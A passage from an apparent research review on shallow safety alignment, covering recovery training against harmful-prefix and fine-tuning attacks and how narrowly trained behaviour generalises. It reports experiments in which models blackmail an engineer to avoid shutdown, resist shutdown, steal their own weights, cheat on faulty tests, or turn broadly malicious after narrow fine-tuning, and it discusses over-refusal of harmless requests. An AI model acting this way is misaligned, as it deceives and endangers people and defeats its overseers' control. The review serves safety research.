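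The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares its answers to ordinary instructions with those of an older OpenAI model, fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. Scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding changed by at most 1.3 points. None of these tests measures whether the model also became more likely to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

The improvement came from the recovery examples rather than from extra safety training in general. Lyu and colleagues showed this by training Llama-2's chat version further on the same safety data, once with ordinary refusals and once with recovery examples. After 25 tokens of a harmful answer, the model trained on ordinary refusals continued harmfully 75.3% of the time, compared with 3.8% for the model trained on recovery examples.

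In Lyu and colleagues' tests, the protection also weakened as the harmful opening got longer. Their recovery examples always contained 50 harmful tokens, and the rate of harmful continuations rose to 20.9% when the test used 100. Qi and colleagues trained with up to 100 tokens but reported tests only up to 40, so their 4.5% figure may not hold for longer openings.

### Other ways to reach later tokens

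Young proposes adding a recovery penalty to the training objective, since ordinary reward training gives a model little reason to change what it does after the outcome is settled. The penalty is

$$\mu\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}\left[\sum_t \gamma^{t-1}\left(1 - \pi(R \mid y_{<t})\right)\right]$$

Here $Q$ is a collection of harmful beginnings and $R$ is a set of tokens that could start a refusal, such as "Sorry". The penalty is high when the model is unlikely to produce any of these tokens. The constant $\mu$ sets the penalty's strength, and a $\gamma$ below 1 makes it weaker at later positions.

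Once the earlier text has settled whether the response is harmful, the best solution multiplies the odds of a recovery token by $e^{\mu\gamma^{t-1}}$. Suppose the base model produces a recovery token 0.1% of the time and $\mu$ is 5. With $\gamma = 1$, the probability rises to about 13% at every position. With $\gamma = 0.98$, it falls to about 0.2% by the hundredth token. Keeping the full penalty at every position avoids this drop, but the total divergence from the base model then grows with the length of the response, which could damage other abilities.

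Young offers this as theory, without experiments. The penalty rewards only the first token of a recovery, and Young's examples of recovery tokens include "I", which could also begin a compliant answer such as "I would start by". Qi and colleagues avoid this problem by training on the whole refusal. Young also points out that stopping partway can be worse than finishing the response and adding context.

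In Bach and colleagues' method, targeted completion, they look for tokens that the base model scores higher than the chat model does in harmful contexts, and penalise the model being trained for giving large scores to the top 100. The model also learns to imitate a teacher whose logits are 1.2 times the chat model's minus 0.2 times the base model's, which exaggerates the changes made by the original safety training.

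When answers started with a harmful opening, the rate of harmful answers fell from 90.1% to 14.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 85.9% to 44.3% for Qwen-2.5-7B. Scores on five tests of knowledge and common sense changed by at most 1.2 points. On Llama-2, targeted completion did about as well as recovery examples, with a harmful rate of 0.5% compared with 0.8%.

It isn't obvious why the penalty should help, because the tokens the base model favours are mostly line breaks, quotation marks and other formatting, not harmful words. The exaggerated teacher may account for much of the improvement.

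### Recovery at any position

A model can learn to recover from a harmful opening and still fail when harmful text appears later. Lyu and colleagues tested this with responses that begin as a refusal and then switch to a short harmful passage. Standard recovery training helped much less with these responses than with ones that were harmful from the start, so they argue that depth alone is an incomplete goal.

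Their alternative trains the model to recover from harmful text anywhere in a refusal. For each example, they consider 32 positions for the harmful passage. They pick the one where the model most strongly prefers continuing the passage to restarting the refusal, and train it to refuse from there. The table gives the share of harmful continuations for Llama-2's chat version, by the position and length of the harmful text:

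| Further training | Start, 25 tokens | Start, 100 tokens | Midway, 25 tokens | Midway, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Recovery from the start | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Recovery at any position | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

Each kind of recovery training did best on the kind of text it had used, although the two performed almost equally on long harmful starts. With Gemma-2-9B, training at any position reduced harmful continuations of the longest midway passages from 24.8% to 6.6%, but increased harmful continuations of the longest harmful starts from 22.6% to 29.2%. Llama-3.1-8B improved on both kinds of text.

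Lyu and colleagues attribute the failures to autoregressive consistency, a model's tendency to continue in the direction it has already taken. Gaps in the training data would explain the same pattern more simply. Ordinary safety data contains no harmful answers that turn into refusals, and standard recovery examples contain no refusals that turn harmful. Both explanations support training on more varied text, but if gaps in the data are the cause, others will probably remain.

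Training the model to recover at any position also reduced the success rate of automated prompt search on Llama-2 from 34.5% to 2.5%. The comparison was with the original chat model, not with one trained to recover at the start, so it doesn't show that the choice of positions caused the drop. Lyu and colleagues present their method as a first step rather than a finished defence.

### Protecting the opening during later fine-tuning

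Recovery training also makes refusals more likely to persist after further fine-tuning. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2's chat version to summarise dialogues, it gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of harmful requests, compared with 2.1% for the recovery-trained version after the same fine-tuning. But when the new data was harmful, the recovery-trained model's rate reached 55.2%, compared with 88.9% for the original.

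For these cases, Qi and colleagues designed a loss that holds the first five tokens near the original model:

$$-\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t}\log \sigma\left(\beta_t \log\frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{original}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

Its gradient is the ordinary SFT gradient with a different weight on each token. If training has made a token $\rho$ times as likely as it was under the original model, the weight is $2/(1+\rho^{\beta_t})$. Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token has become ten times as likely, its weight is 0.48 if it comes first, 0.02 if it is one of the next four and 0.89 if it comes later. The opening soon stops changing, while the rest of the response trains almost normally.

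With this loss, unsafe answers after the summarisation training fell from 23.4% to 3.2%, while the summaries' score for overlap with reference summaries dropped only slightly, from 51.7 to 50.1. The constraint reduced performance more on GSM8K, the school mathematics test. Standard SFT raised accuracy from 25.5% to 41.7%, but constrained training raised it only to 37.4%, losing about a quarter of the gain. Standard SFT on mathematics had also left unsafe answers at just 3.3%, so there was little room to improve safety.

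The drop in mathematics accuracy would make sense if the first tokens help determine how the model solves a problem, as the experiments with trained openings suggested. But a Gemma model showed no drop, scoring 63.6% on GSM8K with the constraint and 63.3% without it.

The summarisation result is weaker evidence for the constraint than it looks. Qi and colleagues' constrained runs also used warmup, which starts with a very low learning rate and raises it over the first ten steps. When they tested the two changes separately, they got these shares of unsafe answers:

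| New training data | Standard SFT | SFT with warmup | Constraint alone | Constraint with warmup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| Harmful answers | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |

When the fine-tuning data was summaries, warmup provided nearly all the protection and the constraint alone provided almost none. This still fits Qi and colleagues' view that large early updates cause the damage. The constraint's weights all equal exactly 1 at the first step, so it can't limit the first update, whereas warmup makes that update small. For a developer with harmless data, warmup alone may be enough. With harmful data, warmup alone was useless and the constraint was essential.

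Restricting the strong constraint to the opening matters. When Qi and colleagues applied a $\beta_t$ of 2 to every token, the model stayed safe but its GSM8K accuracy fell to 2.1%. When they applied 0.1 to every token, 86.2% of the model's answers were unsafe after training on harmful data.

### Constraining words instead of positions

A refusal can contain important words after the fifth token, and a new task may require the model to begin its answers differently. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes constraining particular tokens wherever they might occur. Its method, PACT, finds the 50 tokens whose probability safety training raised most in answers to harmful requests. These include "cannot" and "assistant", but also "I", "or" and the comma. During later fine-tuning, PACT penalises changes in how the model divides its probability among these tokens,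 but does not constrain the other tokens.

Wang and colleagues compared PACT with Qi and colleagues' constraint, using LoRA and training data in which a tenth of the examples were harmful. These are their results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Training | Accuracy on GSM8K | Harmful answers on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 7.0% |
| Standard SFT | 81.7% | 94.5% |
| First five tokens constrained | 56.0% | 80.0% |
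| PACT | 80.9% | 29.5% |

The position constraint eliminated the entire gain in mathematics here, and most answers were still harmful. With Llama-3.1-8B, it did not reduce accuracy, but 78.5% of answers were harmful, compared with none under PACT.

PACT's advantage comes only partly from choosing the right tokens. In a separate experiment on classifying news, Wang and colleagues added its components one at a time. Penalising changes to the whole vocabulary left 73.0% of answers harmful, and limiting the penalty to the 50 tokens reduced this only to 69.0%. The share fell to 51.5% when they also gave more weight to the tokens that safety training had changed most.

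The largest improvement, to 10.5%, came from changing the reference the model should match. On a harmful training example, the original model is given a harmful request and part of a harmful answer, which lowers even its probability of refusing. PACT corrects for this by mixing in the original model's predictions when it isn't given the request. A last adjustment, which fades out this correction later in the response, raised the figure slightly, to 13.5%.

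When the news data contained no harmful examples, standard SFT barely affected refusals. Harmful answers rose from 7.0% to 8.0%, while PACT reduced them to 6.0% but lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. PACT therefore seems most useful when a developer can't be sure the data is clean. Wang and colleagues tested whether models still refuse harmful requests, but not whether they can return to a refusal, so PACT addresses only the erosion of refusals.

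Developers can also try to repair a model after fine-tuning has weakened its refusals. Bach and colleagues fine-tuned three models on ordinary instructions with LoRA, which raised their rates of harmful answers to between 21% and 26%. Targeted completion then cut these rates to 1.0% or less. A repaired model can still be easy to divert, however. In a test with harmful openings, one gave harmful answers 44.5% of the time, compared with 78.4% before the repair and 47.4% before the LoRA fine-tuning.

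The ease of repair suggests that much of the safety behaviour survives fine-tuning. Yisen Wang of Peking University argues in a talk, *Finding & Reactivating Safety Mechanisms of Post-Trained LLMs*, that later training masks safety and that a lightweight adjustment to the model's internal representations can reactivate it.

### Does the choice of training method help?

Instead of adding a special defence, a developer could choose a different method for the original safety training. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained the base versions of three models with SFT, with SFT on examples that reason about safety before answering, and with ORPO, a preference method that needs no reference model. They measured harmful answers to adversarial prompts and refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous:

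| Model | Harmful: SFT | Harmful: reasoning | Harmful: ORPO | Harmless refused: SFT | Harmless refused: reasoning | Harmless refused: ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.8% | 45.3% | 21.8% | 59.6% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 44.2% | 38.6% | 3.4% | 36.0% | 0.8% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.3% | 36.6% | 18.8% | 62.4% | 24.0% | 32.0% |

ORPO resisted adversarial prompts best but refused about a third of the harmless requests. Training on reasoning caused fewer mistaken refusals than plain SFT in every model, and almost none in Gemma, but more than a third of the adversarial prompts still succeeded.

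Nguyen and colleagues also looked inside the networks for three properties: refusal should not depend on a few fragile components, making the model safer should not damage its other abilities, and developers should be able to correct its behaviour with small, targeted edits. No method achieved all three. "Shallow" in their title therefore refers to where the network computes a refusal, and a refusal spread across many components could still fail if the response started badly.

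They call this result a trilemma, but it doesn't show that the properties conflict. Some of the failures seem to depend more on the model than on the training method. When Nguyen and colleagues steered the models' activations towards refusal, Llama's score on a knowledge test fell to between 0 and 4% under all three methods, while Gemma's stayed stable.

The methods also used different training data. The two SFT methods used 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts, while ORPO used 11,179 examples built from the safety dataset. This could partly explain why ORPO resisted attacks better and often refused harmless requests. Nguyen and colleagues left out online methods, in which a model trains on its own new responses, so the comparison doesn't cover the RLHF that many developers use.

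### Larger models and models that reason

Nearly all this evidence comes from models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and the smallest model that Wang and colleagues tested has 1 billion. Bach and colleagues name larger models as a next step. These experiments don't show whether a larger model would recognise harmful text more reliably and recover with less training, or continue a harmful answer more competently.

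The most direct test of recovery in reasoning models is Bach and colleagues' work on Qwen-3-8B. On 384 harmful requests with harmful openings, training with targeted completion reduced harmful answers from 369 to 63. Safe answers that included explicit reasoning about safety rose from 9 to 196, which Bach and colleagues interpret as better deliberation. But safe answers without such reasoning rose by nearly the same factor, from 6 to 125. About 60% of the safe answers contained reasoning about safety both before and after training, so the model may just have become more likely to refuse, with or without deliberating.

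A model that reasons before it answers may not reach a refusal until hundreds of tokens into its output. A constraint on the first five tokens would then preserve how the reasoning begins but leave fine-tuning almost free to change whether the model refuses.

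## How far does fine-tuned behaviour carry beyond its training examples?

A model that has learned to refuse a dangerous request in English won't necessarily refuse it in Swahili, ten turns into a conversation, or while working through someone's email. The scope of fine-tuning is the range of situations in which it changes the model's behaviour. The divergence curves instead measure position, which is where in a response the change occurs.

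The range of prompts that fine-tuning affects can vary independently of where in the answer the change appears. Training a model to open every answer with "Certainly!" changes one token at the start of every answer. Training it on a false fact about baking changes only answers about baking, and the fact may not come up until 200 tokens in.

Divergence curves average over prompts, so they don't show how widely a change applies. Suppose tuning moves the first-token distribution by 2.2 nats on 10 prompts out of 100 and has no effect on the other 90. The average is 0.22 nats, the same as if tuning had moved all 100 by 0.22. Qi and colleagues' refusal curves also cover only harmful instructions, so they don't show whether tuning changed the responses to other prompts.

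### Two opposite predictions

Knowing that fine-tuning mainly changes the first tokens isn't enough to tell how far the behaviour carries, because it supports two opposite predictions. The behaviour could be brittle. If training changed only the first few predictions, the behaviour depends on the model producing the right opening, which it may not do in an unfamiliar situation. Or the behaviour could spread widely, because the opening shapes the rest of the response. A small change that happened to apply to every opening would then alter whole responses everywhere.

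The earlier example with two openings shows which part of the first prediction is right. Suppose that on an unfamiliar request the tuned model opens with "Sorry" only 50% of the time, instead of 99%, and with "Sure" otherwise. It then complies 50% of the time overall, because it still complies 95% of the time after "Sure" and 5% after "Sorry". If tuning had also reduced compliance after "Sure" to 50%, the overall figure would be 27.5%. Shallow adaptation doesn't provide this second safeguard, but the safeguard would help only if it also carried over to the unfamiliar request, which isn't guaranteed.

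The second prediction has a similar gap. Autoregressive consistency explains how an opening determines the rest of one response, but not why the model would choose that opening on a prompt unlike its training data. A more defensible prediction than either is that a shallow change should carry over in an all-or-nothing way, with the model showing most of the fine-tuned behaviour on new prompts where it produces the trained opening and little of it on the rest.

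None of the following studies measured how predictions changed by token position, so any link from them to shallow adaptation is an inference.

### Training on test cases and training on reasons

Good evidence of brittleness comes from Anthropic's attempts to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one of these, a model can avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime:

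| Training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |

To get the examples with reasoning, the researchers added instructions to the system prompt while generating responses, then deleted those instructions before training. In the best version, they told the model to acknowledge uncertainty openly and to oppose deception.

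A fourth dataset, in which the user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice, matched the best result with only 3 million tokens. Although these conversations look much less like the test, the model trained on them also did best on a separate automated audit covering many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test lowered the test score without reducing misalignment on the held-out audit measures. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained partly on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas.

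Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document on how Claude should behave. When they skipped this step and relied on the advice format alone, the misalignment rate was 19%, barely below where it started.

They conclude that teaching a model why an action is right generalises better than showing it the action. But the difference may partly reflect how predictable the training text was. They describe the plain examples as on-policy, meaning that the model wrote them itself, and it already behaved well in 78% of cases. It would have found most of that text easy to predict, and SFT changes a model only slightly when the tokens are predictable. The responses with reasoning were generated using a prompt that was left out during training, so they were probably harder to predict and gave the model more to learn.

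The training contexts mattered too. Anthropic's safety data for Claude 4 consisted almost entirely of chat, while the failures appeared when models could use tools such as email. In a reinforcement learning experiment, Kutasov and colleagues added tool definitions and more varied system prompts without changing the users' harmful requests. The model never needed the tools, yet its behaviour in the dilemmas improved faster. In another test, Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI in the story was called Claude than when it had another name. The effect of safety training apparently depended partly on the name, much as subliminal learning depended on words in the system prompt.

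It isn't clear that shallow adaptation causes this brittleness. Kutasov and colleagues scored whole responses, and the decisive step can come late in them. In one sample response after the advice training, the model works through five options, including blackmail, and accepts the shutdown only after hundreds of tokens. But the opening might already have determined that decision. The response starts with "Let me analyze what options I have", whereas a typical blackmailing response starts with "Given my primary goal".

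Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training at Anthropic "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey offers this as an overall judgment about training, without measurements by token position.

Training against a specific test can still improve behaviour outside that test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that improved scores on public safety benchmarks for one failure at a time, such as deception or sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These are again behaviour scores, so they don't show which tokens changed.

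### A measure of how much tuning affects a prompt

If fine-tuning is brittle, its effect inside the network should be weaker on unfamiliar prompts. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, propose a way to measure this, which they call the tuning contribution. They run the tuned model on a prompt and, at each layer, give the same input to the base model's version of that layer. The base layer's output is the pre-training component $P_l$. The difference between the two layers' outputs is the fine-tuning component $F_l$. Adding these up over the layers gives

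$$\text{TuCo} = \frac{\left\|\sum_l F_l\right\|_1}{\left\|\sum_l P_l\right\|_1 + \left\|\sum_l F_l\right\|_1}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. The result is between 0 and 1.

The fine-tuning component affects behaviour. When Nuti and colleagues made it 25% larger throughout the chat version of Llama-2-13B, the model's agreement with statements of Christian belief rose by 24%.

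Chat conversations generally had a higher tuning contribution than ordinary web text, and the difference was clear for eight of nine models. When the same harmful requests were translated into five languages, Llama-2-13B's tuning contribution followed each language's share of the web, with English highest, then Japanese, Hungarian, and finally Swahili and Malayalam.

Other models fit this pattern less well. The table gives the chance that a random request in the language named has a higher tuning contribution than one in Swahili or Malayalam, so 0.5 would mean no difference:

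| Model | English | Japanese | Hungarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Vicuna-13B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Vicuna-7B | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.77 |
| Zephyr-Gemma-7B | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

The tuning contribution is higher in English in every model, but Gemma's is usually lower in Japanese than in Swahili or Malayalam. The amount of text in a language therefore doesn't fully explain the differences.

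Because the measure is a ratio, it can also fall when the absolute effect of fine-tuning stays the same. If the fine-tuning component $F$ stays at size 1 while $P$ grows from 9 to 19, the tuning contribution falls from 0.10 to 0.05.

Nuti and colleagues calculate the measure only at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the first token of its response. Their results are therefore the closest existing evidence for the first prediction, that the change to the opening weakens on prompts unlike the training examples. But without values for later tokens, we can't tell whether the change weakens more at the opening than in the rest of the response. Those values would be easy to get, since the same calculation works on a prompt followed by part of a response.

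### Narrow training with broad effects

In other experiments, the effects of fine-tuning spread much further than intended. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4o fine-tuned on code with hidden security flaws gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that training data other than insecure code can also cause broad misalignment. They wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, while the matching correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong answers about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers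 had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones.

The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so it isn't just the loss of refusals. It appeared under reinforcement learning too, when Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for incorrect answers. Because a reward carries far less information than a written example, they infer that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already contains a representation of it.

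They looked for that representation with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into features, only a few of which are active at once. They picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity rose most after training on bad advice, then added each one to the original model's activations to see whether it caused misbehaviour.

The strongest feature, a "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misbehaviour. The change in its activity separated all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones. Several other top features concerned sarcasm and satirical bad advice.

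Wang and colleagues argue that a model learns many characters in pre-training, some of them malicious. Fine-tuning on bad car advice makes such a character more active, because this raises the probability of the bad advice and so lowers the training loss. But the same character also gives bad advice about money, health and other subjects.

The broad effect was easy to undo. Thirty-five training steps on secure code brought the code-trained model's misalignment score almost to zero, and the same number on correct health advice brought it to 0.5%. But the model retrained on health advice wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Evidently, retraining can largely remove the broad misalignment without fully removing the habit of writing insecure code.

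A persona could plausibly be the early choice that sets the course of a response. Characters such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy persona" appeared by name in the reasoning of some of the misaligned models. But Wang and colleagues note that many of the top features resemble ones that stay active over long stretches of text. A persona feature could therefore alter predictions throughout an answer, which wouldn't be shallow adaptation.

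They averaged feature activity over all tokens except the system message, so the results can't distinguish these possibilities. A follow-up, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), also averages over tokens.

A direct test would be to add the toxic persona feature only while the model writes its first five tokens. If the rest of the answer were still malicious, that would show that the opening is enough to make it so.

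A model's capability may also matter. Owain Evans, who leads the research group TruthfulAI, says in an interview summarised by Qureshi (2026) that stronger models are more vulnerable to emergent misalignment than weaker ones.

### A sentence that carries a habit to new subjects

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, come closest to varying position and scope in the same experiment. They taught Qwen3-4B to put its final answer in a box, using only mathematics questions, and then asked it about other things, such as gift ideas. In some versions, they put an extra sentence before each training answer:

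| Training answers | Non-mathematical answers with a box |
|---|---|
| Boxed answers only | 10.3% |
| With a neutral opening sentence | 62.5% |
| With an opening sentence stating the rule | 94.5% |
| The same, with no loss on the box itself | 97.4% |

The rule was "I always put my final answer in" a box. De la Fuente and Conmy's explanation is that a model tends to act on this sentence once it has written it. Starting the model's answer with the sentence also made the model more likely to box its final answer.

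This mechanism underlies the second prediction and works against the first. The box comes at the end of an answer, so training on boxes alone taught the model a late change, which stayed mostly within mathematics. When the training answers also had a sentence added at the start, the habit spread almost everywhere.

The habit still generalised well when de la Fuente and Conmy varied where the training text stated the rule, placing it equally often in each of the first five sentences. They didn't measure where the model's predictions changed.

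They can't explain why the neutral sentence, saying only that the question came from a larger set of problems, worked as well as it did. The model may have learned to write the sentence before any answer and to treat it, rather than the mathematics, as the cue to box its answer. Deleting the sentence from the model's answers and letting the model continue would test this. Other neutral sentences had weaker effects, down to 21.5%.

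Training on explicit reasons also strengthened two more complex behaviours: concern for animals and resistance to being shut down. In shutdown tests of up to eight turns, the model trained on the most explicit reasons resisted most. Judges scored whole conversations, so the results don't show whether the behaviour first appeared at the start of each reply.

The same work tested two lessons about keeping a trained behaviour without damaging the model. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on answers by Claude that reflect a philosophy of impermanence, which should make a model less inclined to protect itself. They measured its accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and how often it chose murder or stole its own weights in fictional scenarios:

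| Training | GPQA accuracy | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | about 40–46% |
| Claude's answers | 48.0% | about 2–3% |
| Claude's answers mixed with Qwen's own answers to ordinary questions | 68.7% | 4.0% |
| Claude's answers, then Qwen's own | 71.2% | 41.0% |
| Claude's answers, ignoring the 5% of tokens most surprising to Qwen | 63.3% | 4.3% |

Mixing in the model's own text from the start preserved both its accuracy and the new behaviour. Adding that text afterwards restored the accuracy but erased the behaviour, much as harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. Conditions varied between some of these runs, so small differences between rows mean little.

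In the last row, training ignored the most surprising 5% of tokens, but the model learned the behaviour almost as well and lost less accuracy. The other 95% of tokens were evidently enough to teach the behaviour, which bears on why SFT acts on the opening. De la Fuente and Conmy don't report where the ignored tokens were, so some surprising openings may have stayed in the training data.

How far fine-tuned behaviour carries also depends on what the training examples have in common. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) compares training on problems that share a topic with the test problems to training on problems that share a way of reasoning with them. Sharing a way of reasoning helped more in all 40 comparisons, even though the same-topic problems looked more like the test problems. The benefit might come from changes to the first tokens of a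 solution, since these can commit a model to an approach, but this is a guess because the experiments scored only final answers.

### How the training prompt changes what a model learns

The same examples can also teach different things depending on their prompts. Researchers showed this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 500 instructions with answers of a chosen length. They gave each training prompt an extra phrase asking for longer or shorter answers than those in the examples.

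The model learned from the difference between the length the phrase requested and the length of the example answers. When the examples were a quarter as long as the answers the phrase would normally produce, the tuned model's answers became about half as long across a range of test prompts. When the phrase asked for answers shorter than the examples, the model's answers generally became longer. The researchers call this window shifting because training moves the whole range of lengths that different prompts produce.

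This fits the argument from predictability, since examples are harder to predict after a phrase that asks for the opposite behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues report a similar result with their dilemmas. Training on examples of good behaviour reduced misalignment more when they put an instruction to "stop at nothing" before the examples.

The shift was strongest when the test prompt used the same phrase as the training prompts, and weaker for phrases further from it. The training also made the model worse at following requests about length. The standard deviation of answer length across phrases was normally 81% of the mean, but it fell to 29% after training on short answers with a phrase that asked for very long ones. Contradictory training phrases had no advantage for getting the shortest possible answers. They shortened answers by 19.0%, compared with 20.1% for training with no added phrase.

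The effect didn't appear in a second experiment, which trained GPT-4.1 on 100 correct solutions to coding problems so that it would stop cheating on faulty tests. Every training prompt led to about the same result.

The researchers measured total length, not how predictions changed at each token position. Length depends directly on when the model ends its answer, which it predicts late, but an opening such as "Here are ten ideas" can also commit the model to a long answer.

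### A test of the link between position and scope

Comparing a behaviour that generalises well with one that doesn't could show whether the position of the changes in a model's output predicts how far a behaviour carries. The test would compare their divergence curves on the same unfamiliar prompts. The boxing models are a convenient place to start. They share a base model and a set of mathematics questions, but one boxes 94.5% of non-mathematical answers and the other boxes 10.3%. De la Fuente and Conmy have also released their data and adapters.

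The comparison should cover mathematics questions, unfamiliar questions with short answers, unfamiliar questions with answers of a thousand tokens or more, and later turns of a conversation. It should score each tuned model against the base model, both on the tuned model's own responses and on a fixed set of responses. Two unrelated base models should serve as the baseline for predictability.

If concentrating the change in the first few tokens makes fine-tuned behaviour generalise poorly, the model that generalises poorly should show the more concentrated change on mathematics questions, and that change should mostly disappear on unfamiliar ones. If it instead helps the behaviour generalise, the model that generalises well should differ from the base model mainly in its first few tokens, on every kind of prompt. If the change is distributed across token positions in the same way in both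 models on mathematics questions, its position doesn't predict how far the behaviour carries.

The boxing pair can't settle this alone, because one of its models has learned to write an extra sentence, so its opening is bound to change more. A second pair should have training answers of the same form. Wang and colleagues' results suggest comparing a model that has emergent misalignment with the same model after a little training on correct health advice. That training removes most of the broad misalignment but less of the habit of writing insecure code. The comparison would need a model with public weights, such as the 14-billion-parameter one in which Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in 2025.

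Divergence curves would still show only a correlation. To test causation, researchers could have the tuned model write the first five tokens of each answer to an unfamiliar prompt and the base model write the rest, then swap the two models' roles. If the tuned opening followed by the base model's continuation reproduced most of the behaviour, the behaviour would be carrying over to unfamiliar prompts through the opening tokens.

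Later turns provide a further check, because the start of a second reply is early in that reply but late in the conversation. If the fine-tuned model diverged sharply from the base model at the start of every reply, it would be selecting the behaviour anew each time. If it diverged sharply only in the first reply and the behaviour still continued, it would be following its own earlier text, and replacing the first reply with one from the base model should stop the behaviour.
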